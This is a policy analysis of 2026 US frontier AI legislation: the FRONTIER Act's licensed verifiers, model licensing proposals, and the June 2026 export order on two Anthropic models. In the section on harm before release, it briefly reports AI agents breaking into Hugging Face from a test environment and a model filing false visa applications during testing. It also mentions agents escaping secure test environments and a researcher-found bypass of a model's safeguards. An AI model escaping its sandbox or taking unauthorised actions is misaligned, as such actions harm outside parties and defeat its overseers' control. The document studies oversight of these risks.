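Fathom, an American nonprofit, adapted the idea to frontier AI and promoted it to state legislators. It supported a 2025 California bill, SB 813, that would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if they volunteered for certification by a private body. The bill did not pass that year.

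Obernolte and Trahan brought IVOs to Congress in early June 2026 with a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft came soon after Illinois legislators passed their audit bill and the White House issued an executive order on AI security. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act revises the draft's rules on frontier models and omits its long sections on jobs, education and research.

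### Three tiers of developer

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties depend on its tier, which is based on its computing power, revenue and spending. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
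|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish a safety framework and follow it; hire a compliance auditor every year; report on risk from internal use |
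| Very large | Frontier developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

Because a developer must meet both financial thresholds, a laboratory that spent $12 billion in three years but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It could train one of the world's most capable models for its own use without publishing a framework. California's higher revenue threshold leaves a similar but wider gap.

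The yearly compliance audit for large developers closely resembles the one in Illinois, and the auditor does not need an IVO licence. The bill is inconsistent about whether officials see the full report. One provision gives them a redacted copy, while another requires the developer to send them an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The states only list subjects that frameworks must cover. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* calls the rulemaking power "narrow", but it could make a real difference to the thresholds developers set for themselves. For example, the Under Secretary might require developers to state in advance which test results would count as crossing a threshold.

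The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. That makes sense for the dollar figures, which inflation erodes, but less sense for compute. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using only 2.5 × 10^25 two years later, and its new model would fall outside the act. The bill requires the Under Secretary to take such advances into account, but only Congress could lower the compute threshold in response.

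### How an IVO gets and loses its licence

An organisation that wants a licence must send the Under Secretary a plan that covers:

- the benchmarks and other methods it will use to judge a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards
- how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them
- how it will keep its methods up to date
- any subcontractors it will use
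- the technical qualifications of the people who will do the work.

The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation in the models it assesses. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise on the decision.

The second finding is hard to make honestly, because an official would need to know which tests reliably reveal a dangerous model, and nobody knows that yet. Anthropic's own threshold for help with novel weapons, for example, does not specify a test result that would cross it. If an IVO's plan were equally open-ended, an official could reject it, or approve it and accept the verifier's later judgment. Under the licence, the government does not have to write the tests, but it still has to decide whether they are good enough.

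The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it seriously departs from the plan or neglects its duties, or if its independence or methods no longer suffice. An IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to have unacceptable mitigation, unless the IVO shows that it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

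This exception gives IVOs a good reason to report faults. It may also lead them to report too many, because a long list of recommendations protects their licence no matter which fault later proves serious. The developer and the Under Secretary would then have to identify the important ones.

IVOs face few other consequences for poor work. The bill makes them immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The victim must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and cannot succeed if the IVO acted consistently with the act and official guidance. Without some protection, few organisations could afford to insure themselves against a disaster costing billions of dollars. But the bill also protects IVOs that were merely careless, so nearly all the pressure to do careful work has to come from the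 Under Secretary.

### From the assessment to an emergency

The bill before the U.S. House gives an IVO much better access than outside evaluators have usually had. On request, a very large developer must promptly provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including those used for internal models. The developer may impose only security rules that are narrowly tailored to protect its secrets, and the IVO must describe any material limits in its report. Officials can ask for the unredacted report and the evidence behind it. Under this rule, they could have read the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public version of METR's review.

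The IVO must report at least every six months and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If it reports on 1 March that the safeguards against biological misuse are too weak, the developer has until 15 March to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and the opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

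The bill is less clear about what happens if the developer's answer is inadequate. It penalises a developer that does not hire an IVO, refuses it access or misses one of these steps, but does not list inadequate safeguards as a violation. A developer could apparently reply that it would change nothing, receive a damning opinion and still comply with the bill. The Under Secretary might prevent this through the rules the bill calls for on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but the bill does not describe those circumstances.

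If an IVO determines that a model's mitigation falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue an emergency order restricting the model. "Imminent" means "present or impending", so the IVO would have to decide whether a dangerous model still months from release qualifies. The 72 hours start when the IVO makes its determination, and a cautious IVO might take weeks to do so after first seeing the evidence.

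For less urgent changes, the IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary can also order another assessment to replicate the findings or follow up an incident. If a second IVO did this, it would check the first one's work, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but the bill does not require such checks at any fixed rate.

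The first IVO report might not appear until more than two years after the bill became law. If the president signed it on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June. If the first IVO with room for a client got its licence on 1 October 2027, very large developers would have until October 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not appear until the spring of 2029. The yearly compliance audits could begin sooner, because developers would have to hire an auditor by January 2028.

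### When benefits outweigh the risk

An IVO would judge a developer's mitigation acceptable if it ensures that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an attack that kills 100,000 people. If the assessor values each life at $10 million, the expected harm is

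0.001 × 100,000 × $10 million = $1 billion a year.

Whether the model passes depends on which benefits the assessor counts:

| Benefits counted | Yearly value | Mitigation acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's profit | $0.4 billion | No |
| Value to users and the developer, compared with having no such model | $6 billion | Yes |
| Extra value compared with an older, safer model | $0.7 billion | No |
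| The same extra value, plus a 1% chance of a medical discovery worth $100 billion | $1.7 billion | Yes |

In every row, the risk is that two licensed IVOs could count differently, letting a developer hire the more generous one. The bill does not specify what to compare the model with or whether to count speculative discoveries, and each IVO would propose its own methods in its plan. The Under Secretary could prevent such differences by including one way of counting in the minimum requirements for assessments.

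The probability of a catastrophe is even harder to settle. If experts could only narrow it to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected harm would range from $100 million to $10 billion. Even the assessor who counted $6 billion in benefits could not then be sure that the model passed.

The standard also compares total benefits with total risk, so it allows more risk from more useful models and can excuse a developer from adding a clearly worthwhile safeguard. In the example, a better filter that cost $50 million a year and halved the risk would prevent $500 million in expected harm, ten times its cost. But if the assessor counts $6 billion in benefits, the model passes without the filter, and would still pass if the chance of an attack were five times higher.

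There is a reasonable argument for considering a model's benefits. A model that speeds up vaccine research might save more lives than it endangers, and a standard that ignored this could keep it off the market. Legislators could let benefits count but also require every safeguard that prevents more harm than it costs. The assessor would still have to estimate the risk, but a developer could no longer use large benefits to justify leaving out a cheap precaution.

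### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification shows how delegated checking can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees had to protect the public's interest while working for a company that wanted the 737 MAX certified quickly. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

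The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. In the original design, the software could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights, Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees, and the software could activate repeatedly based on a single sensor. Key FAA officials did not learn of the change, and the agency agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

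A House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA had failed in its oversight. It also criticised conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who acted for the agency. That December, Congress gave the FAA more control over who could do this work and banned manufacturers from interfering with them.

IVO staff would not work for the developer, which avoids the most obvious weakness. But IVOs could still miss a change made after an assessment, as the FAA did. The bill gives an IVO information "upon request", but does not clearly require a developer to tell the IVO when it changes a model. The developer must publish a report when it releases a substantially modified model, so the IVO would learn of that change, but it might not learn of a new version used only inside the company unless it knew to ask. The Under Secretary could fix this with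 a rule requiring developers to notify their IVO of every substantial modification.

The FAA also needed enough experts of its own to question what Boeing told it. The June draft provided for such expertise better than the July bill does. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the usual government scale. The July bill names no budget for overseeing IVOs. It lets the Under Secretary charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

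### Private expertise and a captive market

Supporters of IVOs argue that Congress cannot write good tests into law because nobody has developed them yet. The conflicting trials with novices support this argument, because a law that specified either the laboratory test or the computer test could have produced a badly wrong estimate of the danger. An IVO could change its methods as the evidence improved, without the delays of agency rulemaking.

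Private verifiers can pay specialists better than most agencies can. Under the bill, an IVO could subcontract the biological tests to one organisation and the cyber tests to another while remaining responsible for the whole assessment. Two IVOs with different methods might find different faults. These are good reasons to let private experts choose the tests, but weaker reasons to let them decide how much risk the public should accept. That is a political choice, and the cost-benefit standard leaves much of it to the verifiers.

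Critics worry that the developers would capture the verification market. Each very large developer would choose its own IVO, and the bill provides no central fund to pay for the work. If six developers were split evenly among three IVOs, an IVO that lost one client would lose half its income from this work, and the other IVOs would know that it had lost the contract for being strict. The Under Secretary might also hesitate to revoke a licence, because the two remaining IVOs would have to take on the third one's clients at short notice.

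Requiring IVOs to be independent of the industry helps only if the Under Secretary defines independence strictly. IVOs would have to disclose their funding and audit their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. But a strict definition would exclude many of the people who know how to assess a frontier model, because most of them have worked for a developer or depended on one for access. The sponsors evidently expect this difficulty, since the bill would have Congress's auditors report on the market every year, including on threats to IVOs' independence.

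Assigning IVOs to developers and paying them from a shared fund would make the IVOs less dependent on their clients. The bill would need an amendment to do this properly, because it requires each developer to retain an IVO. A fund would also give the Under Secretary a steady income to keep enough IVOs in business that revoking one licence would not leave developers without a verifier.

### State laws and the bill's prospects

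The sponsors changed several other parts of the June draft. That draft put all developers with more than $500 million in revenue in a single tier and required each to have an IVO check both compliance and adequacy. CAISI would have licensed the IVOs. Under the July bill, the new Under Secretary licenses them, and only the very large developers need one. The bill also shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, adds the emergency orders, and drops the draft's protection for whistleblowers.

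The sponsors also rewrote the provision on state law. The June draft would have blocked state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, but only for three years. The July bill would leave states freer to regulate AI in other ways, but it would indefinitely block their requirements on three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting.

The bill prohibits "new substantive obligations", which could start a dispute over whether laws already in force count as new. The sponsors clearly intend them to count, since the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the clause targets. The ban on state auditing requirements would also cover California's proposal to embed evaluators at developers.

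Under the bill, California would lose both its reporting rules and SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban applies wherever a developer makes such statements, whereas the federal ban covers only knowingly inaccurate or misleading statements in the report that accompanies a model. But the bill does not affect general laws that do not target AI developers, so California could probably continue its lawsuit against OpenAI under its unfair competition and nuisance laws. State attorneys general could also choose to receive IVO reports and sue developers for breaking the federal act.

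OpenAI partly supported the act in September 2026, backing outside audits. It would be among the first companies required to hire an IVO, so its position makes it harder for others to argue that giving auditors access is unworkable. But a company in its position would also benefit from one set of federal rules in place of several state ones, so its support is weak evidence that the audits would be strict.

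*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a risk-based national framework. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, and lists no further action as of early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

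## Licensing the model before release

The FRONTIER Act would license the verifiers, but a developer could still release a new model without the government's approval. Under model licensing, the developer has to wait for that approval, and the model stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive. Stricter versions also require permission to train a model or use it inside the company.

A licence therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a test score is too close to a limit to show whether the model exceeds it, a licensing authority could refuse the model, whereas an official who had to prove that the model was over the limit would have to allow its release.

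Anthropic has drafted a bill that puts the burden of blocking a release on the government. The Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

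### What a licensing rule has to settle

The rule must specify which models require a licence. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law, covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The criteria do not include revenue, so they would cover even a laboratory with no customers. ARI wants the regulator to review the compute figure regularly and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities. A definition based on capabilities would be harder to apply, because someone would have to test a model to find out whether the rule covered it.

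The developer then files the evidence a reviewer would need: the model itself, the test results, a record of the elicitation and an account of the safeguards. ARI does not propose a licence for each model, but its list of what a safety framework must contain would work well for a licence application. For each type of risk, the developer would explain how it tests for the danger and why the method is good enough. It would also express its thresholds as model behaviour or test results, which the largest developers now mostly avoid.

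Officials, private verifiers or both could review the application. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, to set standards for frontier models. The government and outside groups would then test the models continuously. A committee aide suggested dividing this work by subject, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Government specialists might test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, and third parties might test whether AI agents deceive their operators.

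The reviewer also needs a standard. *Check Before Launch*, a proposal from the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), reduces it to one question, "Is this model safe to release?" A developer could not predict the answer, and Sexton concedes that any answer is an assessment, not a scientific fact. A more usable standard would specify tests and the results required to pass them. For biological misuse, it might require filters to stop a set share of disguised requests, or limit how much the unfiltered model may improve novices' results on particular tasks.

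A time limit needs a rule for what happens if the reviewer misses it. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release. Khan points out that CAISI could not block the model, and that the developer could release it if CAISI did not finish in time. An understaffed agency would in effect approve any model it failed to review by the deadline. If a missed deadline counted as refusal instead, the same agency would hold back safe models, and an official could punish a company by doing nothing. One compromise would let the developer serve a small group of vetted customers once the deadline had passed.

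Licences can also carry conditions. Sexton suggests giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access before anyone else, so they have time to fix weaknesses the model can find. The licence could also require the developer to keep the filters and monitoring it described in its application.

Developers keep changing their models after release, so the rule has to specify which changes require a new review. Reviewing every update would overwhelm the authority, but exempting "minor" ones would let the developer decide which were minor. Instead, the developer could rerun the licence's tests after each update and return to the reviewer if any score exceeded the level in the approved application. Giving the model new tools would also have to count as an update.

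A developer refused a licence would want a fast appeal, since a model can lose much of its commercial value within months. A court could become involved quickly, as in ARI's timetable for emergency orders. An order to halt development, internal use or release would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order. In a licence appeal, by contrast, the developer would probably have to show that the reviewer had made a mistake.

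### Where a developer's own threshold could fit

Legislators could require a licence only for models that exceed the developer's own capability threshold. This would be the weakest option, because the developer writes the threshold and runs the test, and could avoid licensing by setting a high threshold or testing lazily.

The threshold could instead become a condition of the licence. If OpenAI's licence included its promise to halt development at the Critical level, OpenAI could lose the right to sell its model for breaking that promise, and it would need the regulator's consent to redefine the level. Under such a licence, Anthropic could not have dropped its unconditional commitment in February 2026 just by publishing a new version of its policy.

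Officials could also replace developers' thresholds with one of their own. Companies with equally dangerous models would then have to meet the same requirements, unlike now. But officials would have to define the threshold while experts still disagree about how to measure the danger.

ARI combines the last two approaches. Developers would keep their own thresholds, but the regulator would set minimum standards for every framework and update them periodically. The regulator could relax a technical requirement as safety science improved, but could not lower the margin of safety. This would stop developers from weakening their commitments at will. It would also mean that a regulator that had set an unnecessarily wide margin in its first year could not easily reduce it.

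### From the 2023 debate to the bills of late 2026

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke those licences. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting for frontier models, and suggested that governments could enforce the standards by licensing development or deployment.

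Congress did not act on these proposals. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government became more worried about overregulation and opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. In 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed a bill that would have required permits for the most advanced systems. Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", a comment that Mowshowitz recorded and mocked.

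State legislators turned to transparency rules, partly because of the controversy over California's vetoed SB 1047, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Developers also asked for rules weaker than licensing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release. In its 2026 blueprint, OpenAI asks for an evaluator that cannot block a model, whereas Altman had earlier proposed an agency that could revoke a licence.

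Senators took up the subject again in September 2026, after a summer in which developers had lost control of AI agents. By then, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on theirs (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senate negotiators also had a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

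On 16 September, ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate's leaders calling for binding government safety standards and for independent evaluators to examine models before companies used them internally or released them. By the end of the month, Senate talks on AI safety had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat he was negotiating with, said the committee would not act before the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

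Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and private verifiers would test the models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other bills that would also create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and calls it the only full licensing regime of the three. Schiff had argued in September that the law should require independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

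The second bill, the SAFE AI Act, comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. They published an outline on 19 November and have since released a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet official safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The third bill, Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, has no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, who led the original with her, has not formally joined the revised version.

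| Proposal | Requirement before release | Who examines the model | How the government can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Official approval | Private verifiers | By withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Meet official safety standards; tests also come before internal use | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary blocks the release |
| ARI's blueprint | A safety framework that meets official minimum standards, including for internal use | Government examiners at first, possibly joined by accredited verifiers later | Emergency order, subject to court review |
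| Third Way's proposal | An independent finding that the model is safe to release | CAISI or private verifiers | A model that fails the review stays off the market |

The SAFE AI Act comes close to requiring a licence. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy says that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used. But as Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, the Secretary has to act to block a model, whereas under the MONITOR Act the developer cannot release a model without approval.

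ARI's blueprint would shift the burden of proof only in a dispute. If someone questioned whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to halt further development or deployment until the dispute was resolved. An examiner's objection could therefore have much the same effect as refusing a licence.

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to enforce than limits on capability growth, since even METR and Anthropic had no agreed way to measure the pace of progress.

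None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which sets them apart from the summer's drafts. All are still far from becoming law. The MONITOR Act will expire with this Congress on 3 January 2027 unless Schiff reintroduces it, and the SAFE AI Act is only a draft. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If the president signed it in July 2027, they would apply from January 2029.

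### Delay and weak official expertise

Companies release new frontier models every few months, while government reviewers can take years. Sexton's example is a sunscreen ingredient that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in June 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia.

A short, fixed review would do less harm than this comparison suggests. If a developer finished a model every three months and each review took 45 days, customers would get every model 45 days late but still get four a year. It would be much worse if models had to queue for review. Suppose five developers each submitted four models a year, 20 in total. A team that spent 45 days on each could review about eight a year, so two teams would finish 16 and leave four waiting. A model submitted at the end of the first year would wait about three months before its review began, and the wait would keep growing.

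Three teams could handle 24 applications, which would be enough to keep up. But if half the models needed a second review after an important update, the total would rise to 30 and the authority would need a fourth team. The rule for reopening a case could therefore affect delays as much as the deadline does.

The government does not have this capacity now. CAISI's budget is about $15 million a year, or $750,000 for each of 20 applications if it spent the money on nothing else. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even a moderate-assurance audit would cost $1 million or more. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have raised the budget to $100 million (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which Sexton considers the minimum. That budget would provide $5 million per application.

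Money alone would not attract enough experts, because developers can usually pay them more. ARI proposes special hiring powers and a permanent oversight team modelled on the Federal Reserve's team for supervising the largest banks. It expects the government to have too few staff for the number of examinations before it lacks the expertise to do them. That is plausible for checking records and repeating tests, but less convincing for judging whether a model could replace a scarce weapons specialist, since few people anywhere can make that judgement well.

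### Protection for incumbents

Critics of OpenAI's 2023 proposal suspected that the company wanted licensing to keep out competitors. A $1 million review would cost 1% of the annual spending of a developer just above ARI's $100 million threshold, but only 0.01% for one that spent $10 billion. Waiting for the review would also hurt newcomers more, because they might have no other model to sell.

These costs are real but probably manageable for a company that already spends $100 million a year on training. The government could also charge fees in proportion to spending and set the same deadline for everyone. A vague standard is a bigger risk to competition, because established companies have more lawyers and closer contacts with the officials who interpret it.

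### Political discretion

A president could use a licensing law to reward allies and punish critics. But the White House already stops some releases without such a law. ARI says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria, and in June 2026 the administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. In late July, it was still unclear how the administration's pre-release review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether the process was truly voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise this approach.

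A licensing statute could improve on it by requiring published criteria and written reasons for each decision. But the statute would also give officials more opportunities to abuse their power, because every release would need their approval. Sexton denies wanting to give the government "a standing veto", but says that a model should not reach the public if it fails the review. That is a veto in practice, so it matters who holds it. Private verifiers might be harder for the White House to influence, though not if the Commerce Secretary still makes the final decision, as under the FRONTIER Act. A commission whose members had fixed terms would offer better protection.

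The courts might limit official discretion as well. Duffield's "prior restraint" refers to rules that require permission before publication, which US courts rarely allow. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. Some courts have treated computer code as speech. If they extended this to model weights, they could strike down a licence that put the burden of proof on the developer. A licence for selling access to a model would be easier to defend because it looks more like regulating a service.

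### Harm before any release

A release licence comes too late to prevent some harms. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, and Anthropic's model submitted false visa applications during testing. Neither incident depended on a release. The SAFE AI Act and ARI's blueprint both cover internal use, and ARI argues that models can reach dangerous capability thresholds inside a company before their public release.

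Testing a model before internal use still carries risk, because testing it requires running it. Both of these incidents happened during such testing. A licensing rule would therefore need security requirements for the tests. Cantwell's framework includes a request for NIST standards on agents that escape secure testing environments.

The government could also require a licence before training begins. The reviewer would have no model to test yet, so they would have to judge the developer's security, test plans and planned computing power. That is enough to decide whether the developer is prepared for a dangerous model, but not whether training will produce one.

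### Foreign developers and downloadable models

Congress could require a foreign developer to get a licence before selling access to its model in the US, much as the EU applies its rules to American companies. But Congress could do little about a company that published its model's weights in another country. Americans could download the model and run it on their own computers, and the developer would need nothing from the US government.

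This gap is already large. The best models with downloadable weights come from Chinese companies and trail the leading American models by some months. Many American companies use these Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt.

American licensing would therefore mainly give defenders time to prepare. Suppose foreign open-weight models were six months behind, and a reviewer refused to license an American model that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws. Defenders would have about six months to fix the flaws before anyone could download a similar model. That time would be especially useful if they had early access to the American model, as Sexton proposes. It would be less useful against dangers that take longer to address, such as help with making a biological weapon. The refusal might also delay foreign developers a little, because they could not train their models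 on the refused model's answers.

Licensing would shorten American developers' lead, but by less than it might seem. A 45-day review would use up a quarter of a six-month lead in sales. It would not slow the developer's research unless the company also needed approval to use the model internally.

The government could partly close the gap by regulating companies that use foreign models. It could prohibit cloud providers from hosting unlicensed models above a certain size, and federal agencies could refuse to buy products built on them. These rules would affect large businesses, whose contracts and records officials can check, but hardly affect a small group running a downloaded model on its own hardware.

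The government could regulate American companies that publish weights, but a licence could control the weights only before publication, because nobody can recall the copies or add conditions to them afterwards. ARI's power to recall a dangerous model would therefore not work, and Sexton's preference for decisions that officials can reverse could not be met. The reviewer would have to test the weights as an attacker could use them, with the safeguards removed and better tools added, because a model that passed easily behind a company's own filters might fail without them.

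Strict rules for American open-weight models could push more American companies towards Chinese ones. To prevent this, the regulator could refuse a model only if it was more dangerous than the models people could already download. Google DeepMind's framework applies similar reasoning to the company's own releases. But the American requirement would then drop whenever a foreign developer released a more dangerous open-weight model, and the least cautious foreign developer could end up setting the standard.

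## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

For 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export control law to two Anthropic models that customers were already using, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The effect was much like that of a licensing requirement, although no American statute requires a licence to release an AI model.

Fable and Mythos are versions of the same underlying model, and Anthropic released both on 9 June. Fable went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for use in defending computer systems. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

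### Eighteen days offline

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad, in the US or on Anthropic's own staff. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter threatened criminal charges.

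Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models worldwide that night. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

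Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption covered the organisations named in an annex and the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He left Fable under the original restrictions.

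He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. His letter said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

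Anthropic had also trained a new filter against the technique Amazon reported. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

The order therefore produced promises that Anthropic cannot revise by publishing a new version, as companies can with safety frameworks. But the promises are vague, and Commerce alone decides whether Anthropic has kept them.

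### How one letter created a licence requirement

BIS can privately send a company an "is informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public comments that usually precede a new rule. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and has often followed them with public restrictions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the Anthropic letter unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

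The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds that the letter cited. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on military intelligence. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.

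The military-intelligence ground fits part of the order, since foreign intelligence services would plausibly want a model that is very good at finding software flaws. But the regulation applies to a short list of countries, while the order also covered a hospital in France and a programmer in Canada. Commerce could argue that a Chinese agent might pose as either, and that Anthropic could not tell them apart. Mayer Brown nevertheless found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

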